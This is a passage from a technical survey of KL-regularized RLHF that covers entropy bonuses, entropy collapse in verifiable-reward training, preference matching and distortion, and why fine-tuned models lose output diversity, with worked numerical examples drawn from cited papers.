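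Flattening also brings back some of the nonsense problem. Suppose that at one position the reference model gives 152,000 useless tokens a probability of 10^−8 each, or 0.15% in total, and gives the rest to one good token. When α equals β, the formula takes the square root of each reference probability. The useless tokens have a combined weight of 15.2 against about 1 for the good token, so they get 94% of the probability before the reward has any effect. When α is a tenth of β, their share is 0.8%. A combined objective is therefore much safer when α is small compared with β.

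### Weighting the two parts of the KL term separately

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, propose separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, has the same target as the combined objective, although their α corresponds to α + β here. They blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity in fine-tuned models. That is somewhat misleading, because removing the penalty would reduce diversity further. The difficulty is that β weights both entropy and cross-entropy, so a developer who lowers it to let the model move further from the reference model also lowers the weight on entropy.

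The combined target is the standard target raised to the power β/(α + β) and rescaled. This resembles raising the sampling temperature, except that it acts on complete responses and so preserves their ranking. Ordinary temperature flattens each next-token distribution separately, which can change the ranking. Suppose one response has probability 0.40 because its first token has probability 0.5 and its second 0.8, and the second token has 20 alternatives with probability 0.01 each. Another response has probability 0.35 because its tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.7, and its second token has only one alternative. At a token temperature of 2, the first response's probability falls to 0.15 and the second's to 0.30.

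Slocum and colleagues tested the idea on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The method beat DPO with a raised token temperature on all nine pairs of quality and diversity measures, and it beat every sampling method they tried on six of the nine. On hard grade-school math problems with 128 attempts each, it solved 10% more than standard DPO, but standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

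They also report that the outputs never became mostly nonsense, even at a whole-response temperature of 11. By the counting argument above, the exact target at that temperature would be almost entirely nonsense, so the trained models can't have been close to it. This is probably because the training loss compares only the responses in the dataset, so nothing raises the probability of random strings. Reinforcement learning with the same weights samples from the policy itself, so it might produce more nonsense.

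### Entropy per token and per response

The entropy of a response is the sum of its next-token entropies, averaged over the policy's responses. If each token contributes 0.5 nats, a 200-token response has an entropy of 100 nats. Many papers instead report the average per token. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) averages over tokens but calls the result the "total entropy" of the response. Unlike a bonus on the average, a bonus on the sum rewards the policy for writing longer responses.

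The gradient of the whole-response entropy, meaning the direction in which training should change the model to raise it, also has a part that common implementations omit. Let h(y) be the sum of the next-token entropies along response y. The entropy is then the sum of π(y) × h(y) over all responses, and the product rule gives

gradient of H = average of [gradient of h(y)] + average of [h(y) × gradient of ln π(y)]

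The first term flattens the distributions at the positions the policy visits. The second makes the policy more likely to visit positions with many options ahead. A typical per-token bonus includes only the first term.

For example, suppose a response can begin with A, which allows one ending, or B, which allows ten, and all eleven responses have the same reward. The target gives each response a probability of 1/11, so 91% of sampled responses begin with B. A per-token bonus without the second term makes the available options at each token equally likely, so only half begin with B. Such training therefore does not converge to the target derived for the entropy bonus.

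At a single position the exact gradient is simple. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, derive it in terms of the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. If token a has probability p_a and the position has entropy H, the rate of change of entropy with the token's logit is

−p_a × (ln p_a + H)

Raising a token's logit increases entropy when the token's surprisal, −ln p_a, exceeds H, the average surprisal of tokens sampled at that position.

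Computing entropy over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens takes a lot of compute, so *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) estimates it from the 500 highest logits. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped entropy value to the learning signal for each sampled token but does not backpropagate through it. This reinforces tokens chosen at uncertain positions without directly flattening the distribution, so it is not a true entropy bonus.

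### How entropy falls during training

The clearest measurements of entropy during training come from training with verifiable rewards in mathematics and code, as do all the experiments in the rest of this section. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Average per-token entropy fell steeply at the start and continued toward zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps.

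Cui and colleagues found that a curve with two fitted constants, a and b, describes the relation between accuracy R and entropy H:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

Accuracy rises as entropy falls and reaches a ceiling of b − a when entropy is zero. A curve fitted to only the first 36 steps predicted the final accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in code. The curve may not be universal, since other studies with different models or training data saw different patterns.

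Entropy and accuracy both change smoothly over the same steps, so a close fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy. Cui and colleagues later raised entropy artificially and found no relation between its level and accuracy. The ceiling therefore describes training in which entropy isn't artificially raised, and it hasn't been tested for learned reward models.

An unregularized objective should end in collapse, but that doesn't explain the speed. Cui and colleagues trace the speed to a covariance. The advantage of a token or response measures how much better it did than expected. In a simplified model where every token probability has its own parameter, one step of size η with an algorithm called natural policy gradient changes the entropy by about

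−η × covariance of (ln π, advantage)

Entropy falls when the choices the policy already favors do well, and rises when rare choices do well. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, a related covariance for ordinary policy gradient closely tracked the changes in entropy. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easy problems, where the model's confident answers are usually correct.

The collapse affects calibration as well as exploration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the more severely a model's entropy collapses, the less reliably its confidence indicates its accuracy.

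### Why bonuses are fragile on long outputs

An entropy bonus is the obvious remedy for falling entropy, but its coefficient is hard to set. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than the other methods. A KL penalty toward the reference model also stabilized entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

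Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* that this sensitivity comes from the size of the vocabulary and the length of the output. At most 1/δ tokens can have a probability of δ or more, so with 152,064 tokens and δ = 0.0001, at least 142,064 must have a lower probability. For each of these, the entropy gradient with respect to probability includes a factor of 1 + ln p, whose magnitude is at least 8.2. The bonus applies this pressure at every position in the output, so the total grows with length. A stray token also does more harm in a long derivation, such as one of 8,000 tokens, because every later step builds on it.

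The argument about length is convincing, but the tail calculation by Hu and colleagues overstates the entropy bonus's effect on each rare token. Training adjusts logits, and the formula from Chen and colleagues contains an extra factor of p_a, the token's probability, which makes the effect on a very rare token tiny. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is a diagnostic, not the size of the actual update. The failure still occurred in their experiments, where a coefficient of 0.05 drove the policy to a uniform distribution over tokens.

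### What replaces the bonus

Several alternatives limit the updates that reduce entropy instead of rewarding entropy everywhere. Cui and colleagues found that the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method blocks updates from a few high-covariance tokens. Their KL-Cov method applies a KL penalty to such tokens, measured against the policy that generated the current batch rather than the fixed reference model. On a 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 52.2% with KL-Cov and 45.8% with GRPO alone.

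Chen and colleagues adjust PPO's clipping, which stops an update from changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion, usually 20%. Letting unlikely tokens gain more probability when they do well increases entropy, and letting them lose more when they do badly decreases it. A developer can adjust these two limits to raise entropy early in training and lower it later.

Other methods keep a bonus but restrict where it applies. In *PAEC*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that many tokens in a long solution are formatting or connecting words that hardly affect what follows. They compute entropy only over the most likely tokens and give more weight to positions where the top two candidates are close. They also add a penalty that applies only when entropy at these positions falls below a fraction of its initial level. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average majority-vote accuracy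 was 41.6% with PAEC, compared with 35.5% with GRPO and 38.7% with a rival method that adapts the coefficient during training. PAEC and the rival method had almost the same average accuracy on single answers, at 32.7% and 32.4%.

Hu and colleagues try to create variety between whole solutions instead of between tokens. For half of the training samples, they add a random number from 1 to 10 to the prompt. The objective rewards entropy mildly on ordinary prompts and penalizes it on numbered ones, so that each number leads to a different solution that the model is confident in. Average accuracy rose from 62.5% with GRPO to 66.0% on one 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 41.2% to 41.4% on Qwen2.5-7B.

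Results for the same method also differ between laboratories. Cui and colleagues found that Clip-Cov and KL-Cov improved Qwen2.5-7B by about 2 percentage points over GRPO. Hu and colleagues retrained that model with both methods, and both scored about 2 points below GRPO. The two teams used different response limits and sets of benchmarks, so their results don't establish which control is best. It also isn't clear that higher entropy is always desirable, since *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* uses low token entropy as its only reward.

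## Does the trained model reproduce the spread of human preferences?

If people choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time, a model that matches this preference answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that training with a KL penalty doesn't aim for this result, even with a perfect reward model. The paper therefore attributes skewed outputs to the training objective. Earlier researchers had attributed them to the reward model, either because one score can't express diverse preferences or because the reward model had overfitted to limited data.

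If people prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, a perfect Bradley–Terry reward scores A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The target's odds of A over B are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(0.85/β). If the reference model answers A 90% of the time and B 10%, its odds are 9 to 1, and at β = 1 the target's odds are 9 × 2.33, or 21 to 1.

| Reference model's split (A/B) | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 |
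|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 95.5/4.5 | 99.998/0.002 |
| 50/50 | 70/30 | 99.98/0.02 |
| 10/90 | 20.6/79.4 | 99.8/0.2 |

Only the uniform reference with β = 1 gives 70/30. No positive β gives 70/30 from a 90/10 reference, because A has the higher reward and its share can only rise above 90%. Stopping training early doesn't help either if A's share moves steadily from 90% toward the regularized optimum.

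Xiao and colleagues present a uniform reference and β = 1 as the conditions for an unbiased target. Other combinations can match a particular pair by coincidence. For example, a 60/40 reference gives 70/30 when β is about 1.9. But each prompt would need its own β, so this does not work as a general method.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which the model practically ignores a minority preference. They show that if the reference model gives one of two responses all or none of their combined probability, the target does too, whatever people prefer.

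A language model's output probabilities are never exactly zero, so the result describes a limit. Suppose the reference model favors B by 99 to 1, while people prefer A by 70 to 30. The target gives B a probability of 97.7% at β = 1 and 2% at β = 0.1. A strong penalty can therefore suppress a majority preference if the reference model gives it low probability, while a weak penalty suppresses the minority preference.

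Xiao and colleagues tested how often the reference model is this lopsided by sampling two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and computing their relative probabilities. These were usually close to 0 or 1, whereas the reward model's preferences between the two responses were much more even. They suspect differences in length are the cause. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, a response with 20 extra tokens is about a million times less likely.

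That explanation also weakens the link to minority opinion. Two responses can have very different probabilities because one is longer, even if both recommend tea. The reference model could recommend tea and coffee equally often overall and still assign very different probabilities to almost any two responses.

### The regularizer that gives a match

Xiao and colleagues next ask which regularizer would make the target equal the reward model's shares. For more than two responses, they use the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry that defines the share of response i as exp(rᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all responses.

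Let R(π) be an unknown function of a response's probability, and add it to the reward. The objective for one prompt is the sum of πᵢ × (rᵢ + R(πᵢ)), with the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢ × R′(πᵢ) + λ = 0

If the policy matches the shares, then rᵢ = ln πᵢ + a constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π × R′(π) = −ln π + constant

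The left side is the derivative of π × R(π). Integrating and then dividing by π gives

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants have no effect on the optimum. C₁ adds the same amount for every policy, and so does C₂/π, because each response contributes πᵢ × C₂/πᵢ = C₂ to the average. The remaining term is −ln π, so the regularizer is an entropy bonus with a weight of 1.

The weight is 1 only because the rewards are log-odds, so rescaling them, as Ziegler and colleagues did, breaks the match.

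### Making it work for text

The plain entropy bonus caused the nonsense problem described earlier. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. For OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, perplexity was 2,344 after training with the bonus and about 7 after training with a KL penalty. The gap was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, with a perplexity of 7.15 for the bonus and 5.48 for the KL penalty.

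The proposed solution is a conditional version, which applies the entropy bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold. Responses below the threshold get a KL penalty with β = 1 instead. The target then matches the reward model's shares among the responses above the threshold, wherever the threshold is set.

The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A whole response of 100 tokens would almost never have a probability that high, so the software presumably applies the threshold to each token. In that case the target multiplies exp(r) by the reference probabilities of the response's unlikely tokens, and the match is exact only among responses with no unlikely tokens, which would include few long responses.

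To test the method, Xiao and colleagues compared two responses to each test prompt. They measured the KL divergence between the shares that the trained model gives the two responses and the shares that the reward model implies, where zero would be a perfect match. On Llama-2-7B, the conditional method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57, with β = 1 and a threshold of 0.3. On OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68, with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5.

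The OPT result is less relevant to minority preferences than it looks. Xiao and colleagues divide the rewards by β before computing the shares, so at β = 0.1 a 70/30 preference becomes 99.98/0.02. At β = 1, which leaves the shares unchanged, the best OPT result was a fall from 1.17 to 0.89. The KL-trained model in that comparison had a reported divergence of 0.00 from the reference model, so training had left it almost unchanged.

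The better match also did not increase variety. In the best OPT run, average length rose from 110 to 229 tokens, and entropy fell from 1.85 to 1.71. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates the model on responses above the threshold, which would reduce diversity.

The metric has two gaps. It compares the language model with the reward model, not with people, so it misses errors in the reward model. It also compares individual strings rather than the opinions they express. Suppose 1,000 possible responses recommend tea and 10 recommend coffee, and people prefer any coffee response to any tea response by 70/30. A policy with a matching divergence of zero would make each coffee response 2.33 times as likely as each tea response, but it would still recommend tea 97.7% of the time.

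### Alignment as distribution learning

Preference matching assumes that a response's share of the output should equal its share of people's choices. Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, start from a more general version of this assumption. They suppose that an ideal language model π° exists and that people's choices reveal its probabilities:

P(a beats b) = π°(a)^γ / (π°(a)^γ + π°(b)^γ)

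The comparisons follow a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward is γ × ln π°, where π° is the ideal model. Training aims to recover π° from the comparisons. If people prefer one answer to another 70/30, then with γ = 1 the ideal model also gives the two answers in a 70/30 ratio, which is preference matching. With γ = 0.5, the ratio is 84.5/15.5.

A revised version of the paper, *Beyond RLHF* (2025), uses this framework to criticize the standard objective. Statistical methods normally weaken a regularizer as data accumulate, because a larger dataset is more reliable. In RLHF, reducing the KL penalty to zero makes the model deterministic, but keeping the penalty prevents the model from fully learning the preferences.

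One proposed remedy is to minimize KL(π ‖ π°) directly, which is equivalent to maximizing the reward plus an entropy bonus of weight γ. Adding a KL penalty toward the reference model gives the combined objective of the previous section. The KL penalty can then shrink to zero as data accumulate, because the entropy bonus still keeps the policy from collapsing.

The paper proves that the error, measured as KL(π° ‖ π), falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that π° is one of a finite set of candidate models and that the compared responses cover the ones π° would give. In a simulation that followed the assumed preference model, the new objective converged on π°, but standard RLHF did not, even with β tuned for each sample size.

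These results don't show how varied a model should be. That depends on γ, which can't be estimated from the comparisons because, for any γ, some ideal model fits the same choices perfectly. *Beyond RLHF* has the developer choose γ, typically between 0 and 1. The framework gives a good reason to keep an entropy term as data accumulate, but the developer must still judge how much weight it should have given the model's purpose.

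The ideal model also depends on who made the choices. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) also treats alignment as learning a distribution. It defines "true human preference" as the distribution of one annotator's preferred data and notes that not everyone shares this preference.

A developer can also specify the desired spread directly. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) describes target distributions that fix a statistic of the output, such as the gender balance of the people mentioned, and otherwise stay as close as possible to the original model. Such a constraint applies to the meaning of the responses, so the number of ways to word an opinion doesn't matter. But the developer must decide in advance which features should vary, and by how much.

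### When a match is the wrong goal

For many prompts, users want the best answer rather than a sample of opinions. If 70% of labelers choose the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, a model that matched them would be wrong 30% of the time. Xiao and colleagues accept this and require a match only for prompts that depend on opinion and have no single correct answer. However, their regularizer applies to every prompt because it has no mechanism for separating these prompts from the rest.

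Even on matters of taste, matching the spread of preferences can leave people less satisfied on average. Suppose 70% of users want A, 30% want B, and each gets a utility of 1 from the preferred answer and 0 from the other. Always answering A gives an average utility of 0.70. Answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. As with expected reward, no mixture of answers can have a higher average utility than the best single answer. Matching therefore needs another justification, such as fairness to the minority or using the model to estimate what a population thinks.

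Xiao and colleagues illustrate the second use with a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers are split 90/10 or 20/80. A model could also give that split in a single response, without randomizing its recommendation.

### Comparisons, people and welfare

If response A wins 70% of comparisons with response B, the share of people who prefer A may not be 70%, because individual choices are noisy and some people care more than others. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much this can reduce average utility. They assume that each user assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1, and prefers a to b with probability σ(κ × (u(a) − u(b))). The constant κ measures how reliably choices follow utility. They write it as β, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.

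In one of their constructions, a minority strongly wants response a and everyone else slightly prefers the alternatives. Suppose κ is 4.6, so that a user picks a worthless response over an ideal one 1% of the time. Suppose also that 18.7% of users assign a utility of 1 to a and 0 to everything else, while the others assign 0 to a and 0.1 to every alternative. Response a then wins half of its comparisons. A model that matched preferences between a and one alternative would produce a 50% of the time, although fewer than a fifth of users want it. The average utility is 0.187 for a and 0.081 for the alternative, but this difference can't be seen in the comparisons.

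The information is lost because the win probability levels off as the difference in utility grows, so strong preferences count for too little. At κ = 4.6, for example, increasing the difference tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, moves the win probability only 4.3 times as far from one half.

Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst case over all populations. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

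(κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

This holds for any number of users. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It skips the reward model and looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. Without a KL constraint, RLHF picks the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons, as the Borda count does in voting theory. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of this rule is at most the square of the limit.

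| κ | Chance of picking a worthless response over an ideal one | Lowest possible guarantee, reached by Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with κ. The proof uses three responses, a, b and c. Most users assign utility 1 to c, 1/κ to a and 0 to b, while a tiny minority wants only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, so the rewards of a and b depend on how often each beats c. The majority almost never picks a or b over c, so the minority's choices can give b a higher reward than a.

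With κ = 10, a minority of 3 users in 10,000 is enough to do this, although the average utility of a is over 300 times that of b. If the reference model almost never produces c and splits its probability evenly between a and b, training moves it toward b by an amount that depends on the KL coefficient β. At β = 1, the best policy with the same divergence from the reference model has about 1.3 times the average utility of the target, and at β = 0.1 it has about 10 times. The penalty limits the damage in this example because a and b differ in reward by only 0.23.

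### The reply on mismatched data

The example requires comparisons dominated by a response that the reference model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared responses come from the reference model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers that question for a version of RLHF that clips rewards to a limited range. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

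They find that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model and is not inherent in RLHF. In a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows roughly as κ × B, where B bounds the log of the ratio of a response's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the reference model. With no mismatch, distortion grows only in proportion to κ, the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

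This answers the most alarming result if developers clip the rewards and collect comparisons on the reference model's own outputs. The InstructGPT pipeline nearly meets the second condition, since labelers compare responses sampled from the model. A developer who reuses a public dataset or another team's reward model has less assurance. The lower limit still applies, so at κ = 4.6 a loss by a factor of 2.34 remains possible in the worst case.

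All these bounds assume that every user receives responses from the same distribution. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) drops that assumption, since chatbots with user accounts often have information about the user, such as custom instructions or stored memories. If half of users want only A and half want only B, every shared distribution gives an average utility of 0.5. Choosing responses based on the user's group can raise that average to 1.

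Their method learns one policy whose output depends on group membership, again from a single comparison per user. With enough data, it meets the optimal distortion limit in every listed group at once, even when groups overlap. Brodkey and colleagues tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The gain depends on how well group membership predicts people's tastes. If it has no predictive value, the worst-case limit is the same as for a single shared distribution.

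## Why do outputs become less varied, and would another divergence prevent it?

Fine-tuned models usually give less varied answers than the pretrained models they come from. Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF reduced variety both among responses to one prompt and across different prompts. The cause could be the training data, the reward, the target distribution or the path training takes toward it. Some researchers blame the direction of the KL penalty and would replace KL(π ‖ π_ref) with forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

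### Which training stage loses variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released the weights from every training stage. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured semantic diversity, the average distance between numerical representations of the responses' meanings.

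The Think and Instruct versions both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think learned from the reasoning of two other models. Instruct started from Think's supervised checkpoint and continued with data from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table gives each change in diversity as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

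| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, so these figures don't directly measure the effect of β. They do matter for the choice of reference model, because if the supervised checkpoint has already lost 62% of its diversity, a strong penalty toward it keeps the policy close to a narrow distribution.

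Different models lose diversity at different stages of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute such differences to how varied the fine-tuning data are. Their own comparison supports this, although the Instruct model was trained from the Think model's checkpoint, so it isn't an independent case.

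Some of the lost variety consisted of incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the fall in diversity remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

A model's wording can also become more varied while its content becomes less varied. On story prompts, an index of lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for the Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An AI judge preferred stories from the Think and Instruct models, which had become less diverse, to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity but won only about half of its comparisons.

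### How the target loses variety

A narrow reference model is one cause of narrow outputs, but training against the reward model can narrow them further, even when it works perfectly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings define a target distribution with nearly all its probability on one kind of response. They base this on the ratio rule, by which the target odds of two responses equal the reference odds times exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

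When two responses are equally likely under the reference model, their relative probability after regularized training depends only on the reward gap and β. GX-Chen and colleagues take a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. The better response becomes e^100, or about 10^43, times as likely as the other. With a Bradley–Terry reward, a gap of 0.1 means people prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, the same gap makes the better response just 2.7 times as likely.

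When two responses have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so their odds are the same under the target as under the reference model for any value of β. This is usual with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer scores 1. If the reference model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the target. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change the ratio between the two correct solutions.

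When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, a particular β makes two responses equally likely:

β = (r₂ − r₁) / (ln π_ref(y₁) − ln π_ref(y₂))

In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, two responses have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, respectively. The balance point is therefore β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13. In their simulation, the preferred response did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

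A balance point exists only if the response with the higher reward is less likely under the reference model, and it differs from pair to pair. In the earlier four-response example, responses 1 and 4 balance at β = 0.98, while responses 3 and 4 balance at β = 0.76. A developer therefore can't choose one β that makes all the good responses equally likely.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested the effect of the coefficient on questions about cultural values. Each question offered two reasonable actions, such as favoring the individual or favoring the group, and the reward always favored the same side. They trained Llama-3.1 with RLHF and GPT-4.1 mini with DPO. In ordinary use, the trained models mostly chose the rewarded side. For the same number of training steps, weaker regularization also made the models worse at adopting the opposite view when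 told to.

In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. This loss is larger than the formula alone implies, because the target for a neutral prompt doesn't determine how the model should respond when asked for the other side. The damage must have spread through the network's shared parameters. The training signal was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary RLHF, which mixes many goals, may do less harm.

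### Typicality bias in the reward

The reward can also favor text the reference model is already likely to write. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to choose responses to which a pretrained model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This preference for familiar text is called typicality bias.

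To see its effect, suppose the reward model's score is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b × ln π_ref(y | x)

where q is the response's quality apart from familiarity and b is the strength of the bias. For simplicity, this treats the reference model as the measure of familiarity. The target becomes

π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x)^(1 + b/β) × exp(q(x, y) / β)

The exponent on the reference model is now above 1, which sharpens the distribution. Suppose one response is twice as likely as another under the reference model and both are equally good. With b = 0.1, the target makes the first response 4 times as likely at β = 0.1 and 64 times as likely at β = 0.02. An unbiased reward would leave the ratio at 2 for any β.

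More preference data wouldn't solve this, because a reward model that predicted annotators perfectly would reproduce their bias. An entropy bonus of weight α could help, because it changes the exponent to (β + b)/(β + α), and setting α equal to b restores the reference proportions among equally good responses. But this requires measuring b, and the bonus would bring back the risk of nonsense text.

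Zhang and colleagues instead change the prompt to ask for several responses with a probability for each, and then draw one from the list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains this technique, called Verbalized Sampling. Relatedly, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls on prompts that called for a uniformly random choice. A model can evidently describe alternatives that it almost never produces in ordinary sampling.

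Typicality bias doesn't explain every case of collapse, and not all models collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that some models' outputs are more varied than the distribution they should match.

### Does reverse KL seek a single mode?

Textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering". A mode here is a cluster of likely outcomes. The usual illustration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimizing reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it across both.

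A small calculation shows why. Suppose the target distribution gives three responses probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and the model can represent only two policies. One is concentrated, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the other is uniform.

| Policy | Reverse KL (averaged over the policy) | Forward KL (averaged over the distribution to match) |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.63 | 1.58 |
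| Uniform | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Reverse KL favors the concentrated policy because the uniform one often produces the middle response, which should be rare. The concentrated policy almost never produces the third response, which should be common, so forward KL favors the uniform policy.

The conflict arises because neither available policy matches the target. If the model could also represent the target probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 exactly, both divergences would be zero for that policy and positive for every other. GX-Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated policy that has a separate parameter for every outcome. Minimizing either divergence reproduced a target distribution with several peaks.

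They place large language models among the flexible cases. That classification is reasonable for a single prompt, since a large network can represent very complicated distributions. It is less certain across millions of prompts, because an update for one prompt also changes the responses to others.

Training with the usual penalty minimizes the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the target π*. If the policy can represent π*, fully minimizing the KL divergence in either direction produces π*, so the outputs are equally varied in both cases.

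### What a forward-KL penalty aims at

Replacing the penalty with forward KL changes the target itself. The new objective is the expected reward − β × KL(π_ref ‖ π). Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ, and therefore

π_fwd(y | x) = β × π_ref(y | x) / (Λ − r(x, y))

The constant Λ is the only value above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula assumes that the reference model can produce a top-scoring response. If it can't, the forward-KL optimum may put probability on responses that the reference model cannot produce, whereas the reverse-KL target never does.

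The next table compares the two targets for the four responses with reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 4.

| β | Penalty | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse KL | 21.0% | 23.8% | 36.2% | 19.1% | 1.35 |
| 1 | Forward KL | 14.9% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 69.8% | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | Reverse KL | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.03 |
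| 0.25 | Forward KL | 3.7% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 92.4% | 0.35 |

The forward-KL target is less varied than the reverse-KL target at β = 1 but more varied at β = 0.25, because under forward KL the probability of a lower-scoring response shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. However, response 1 keeps the most probability of the three lower-scoring responses, although it has the lowest reward.

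The same β has different effects under the two penalties, so it is fairer to compare targets with equal expected reward. The forward-KL target at β = 1 has an expected reward of 3.01 and an entropy of 0.93. The reverse-KL target reaches the same expected reward at a β of about 0.59, with an entropy of 1.01. Forward KL therefore doesn't guarantee more variety, though other rewards and reference models could reverse this order.

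Both penalties belong to a family called f-divergences, which also includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the chi-squared penalties that some theorists use against overoptimization. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) over the reference model's responses. When f is smooth and every response keeps some probability, the optimum satisfies

f′(π(y) / π_ref(y)) = (r(y) − c) / β

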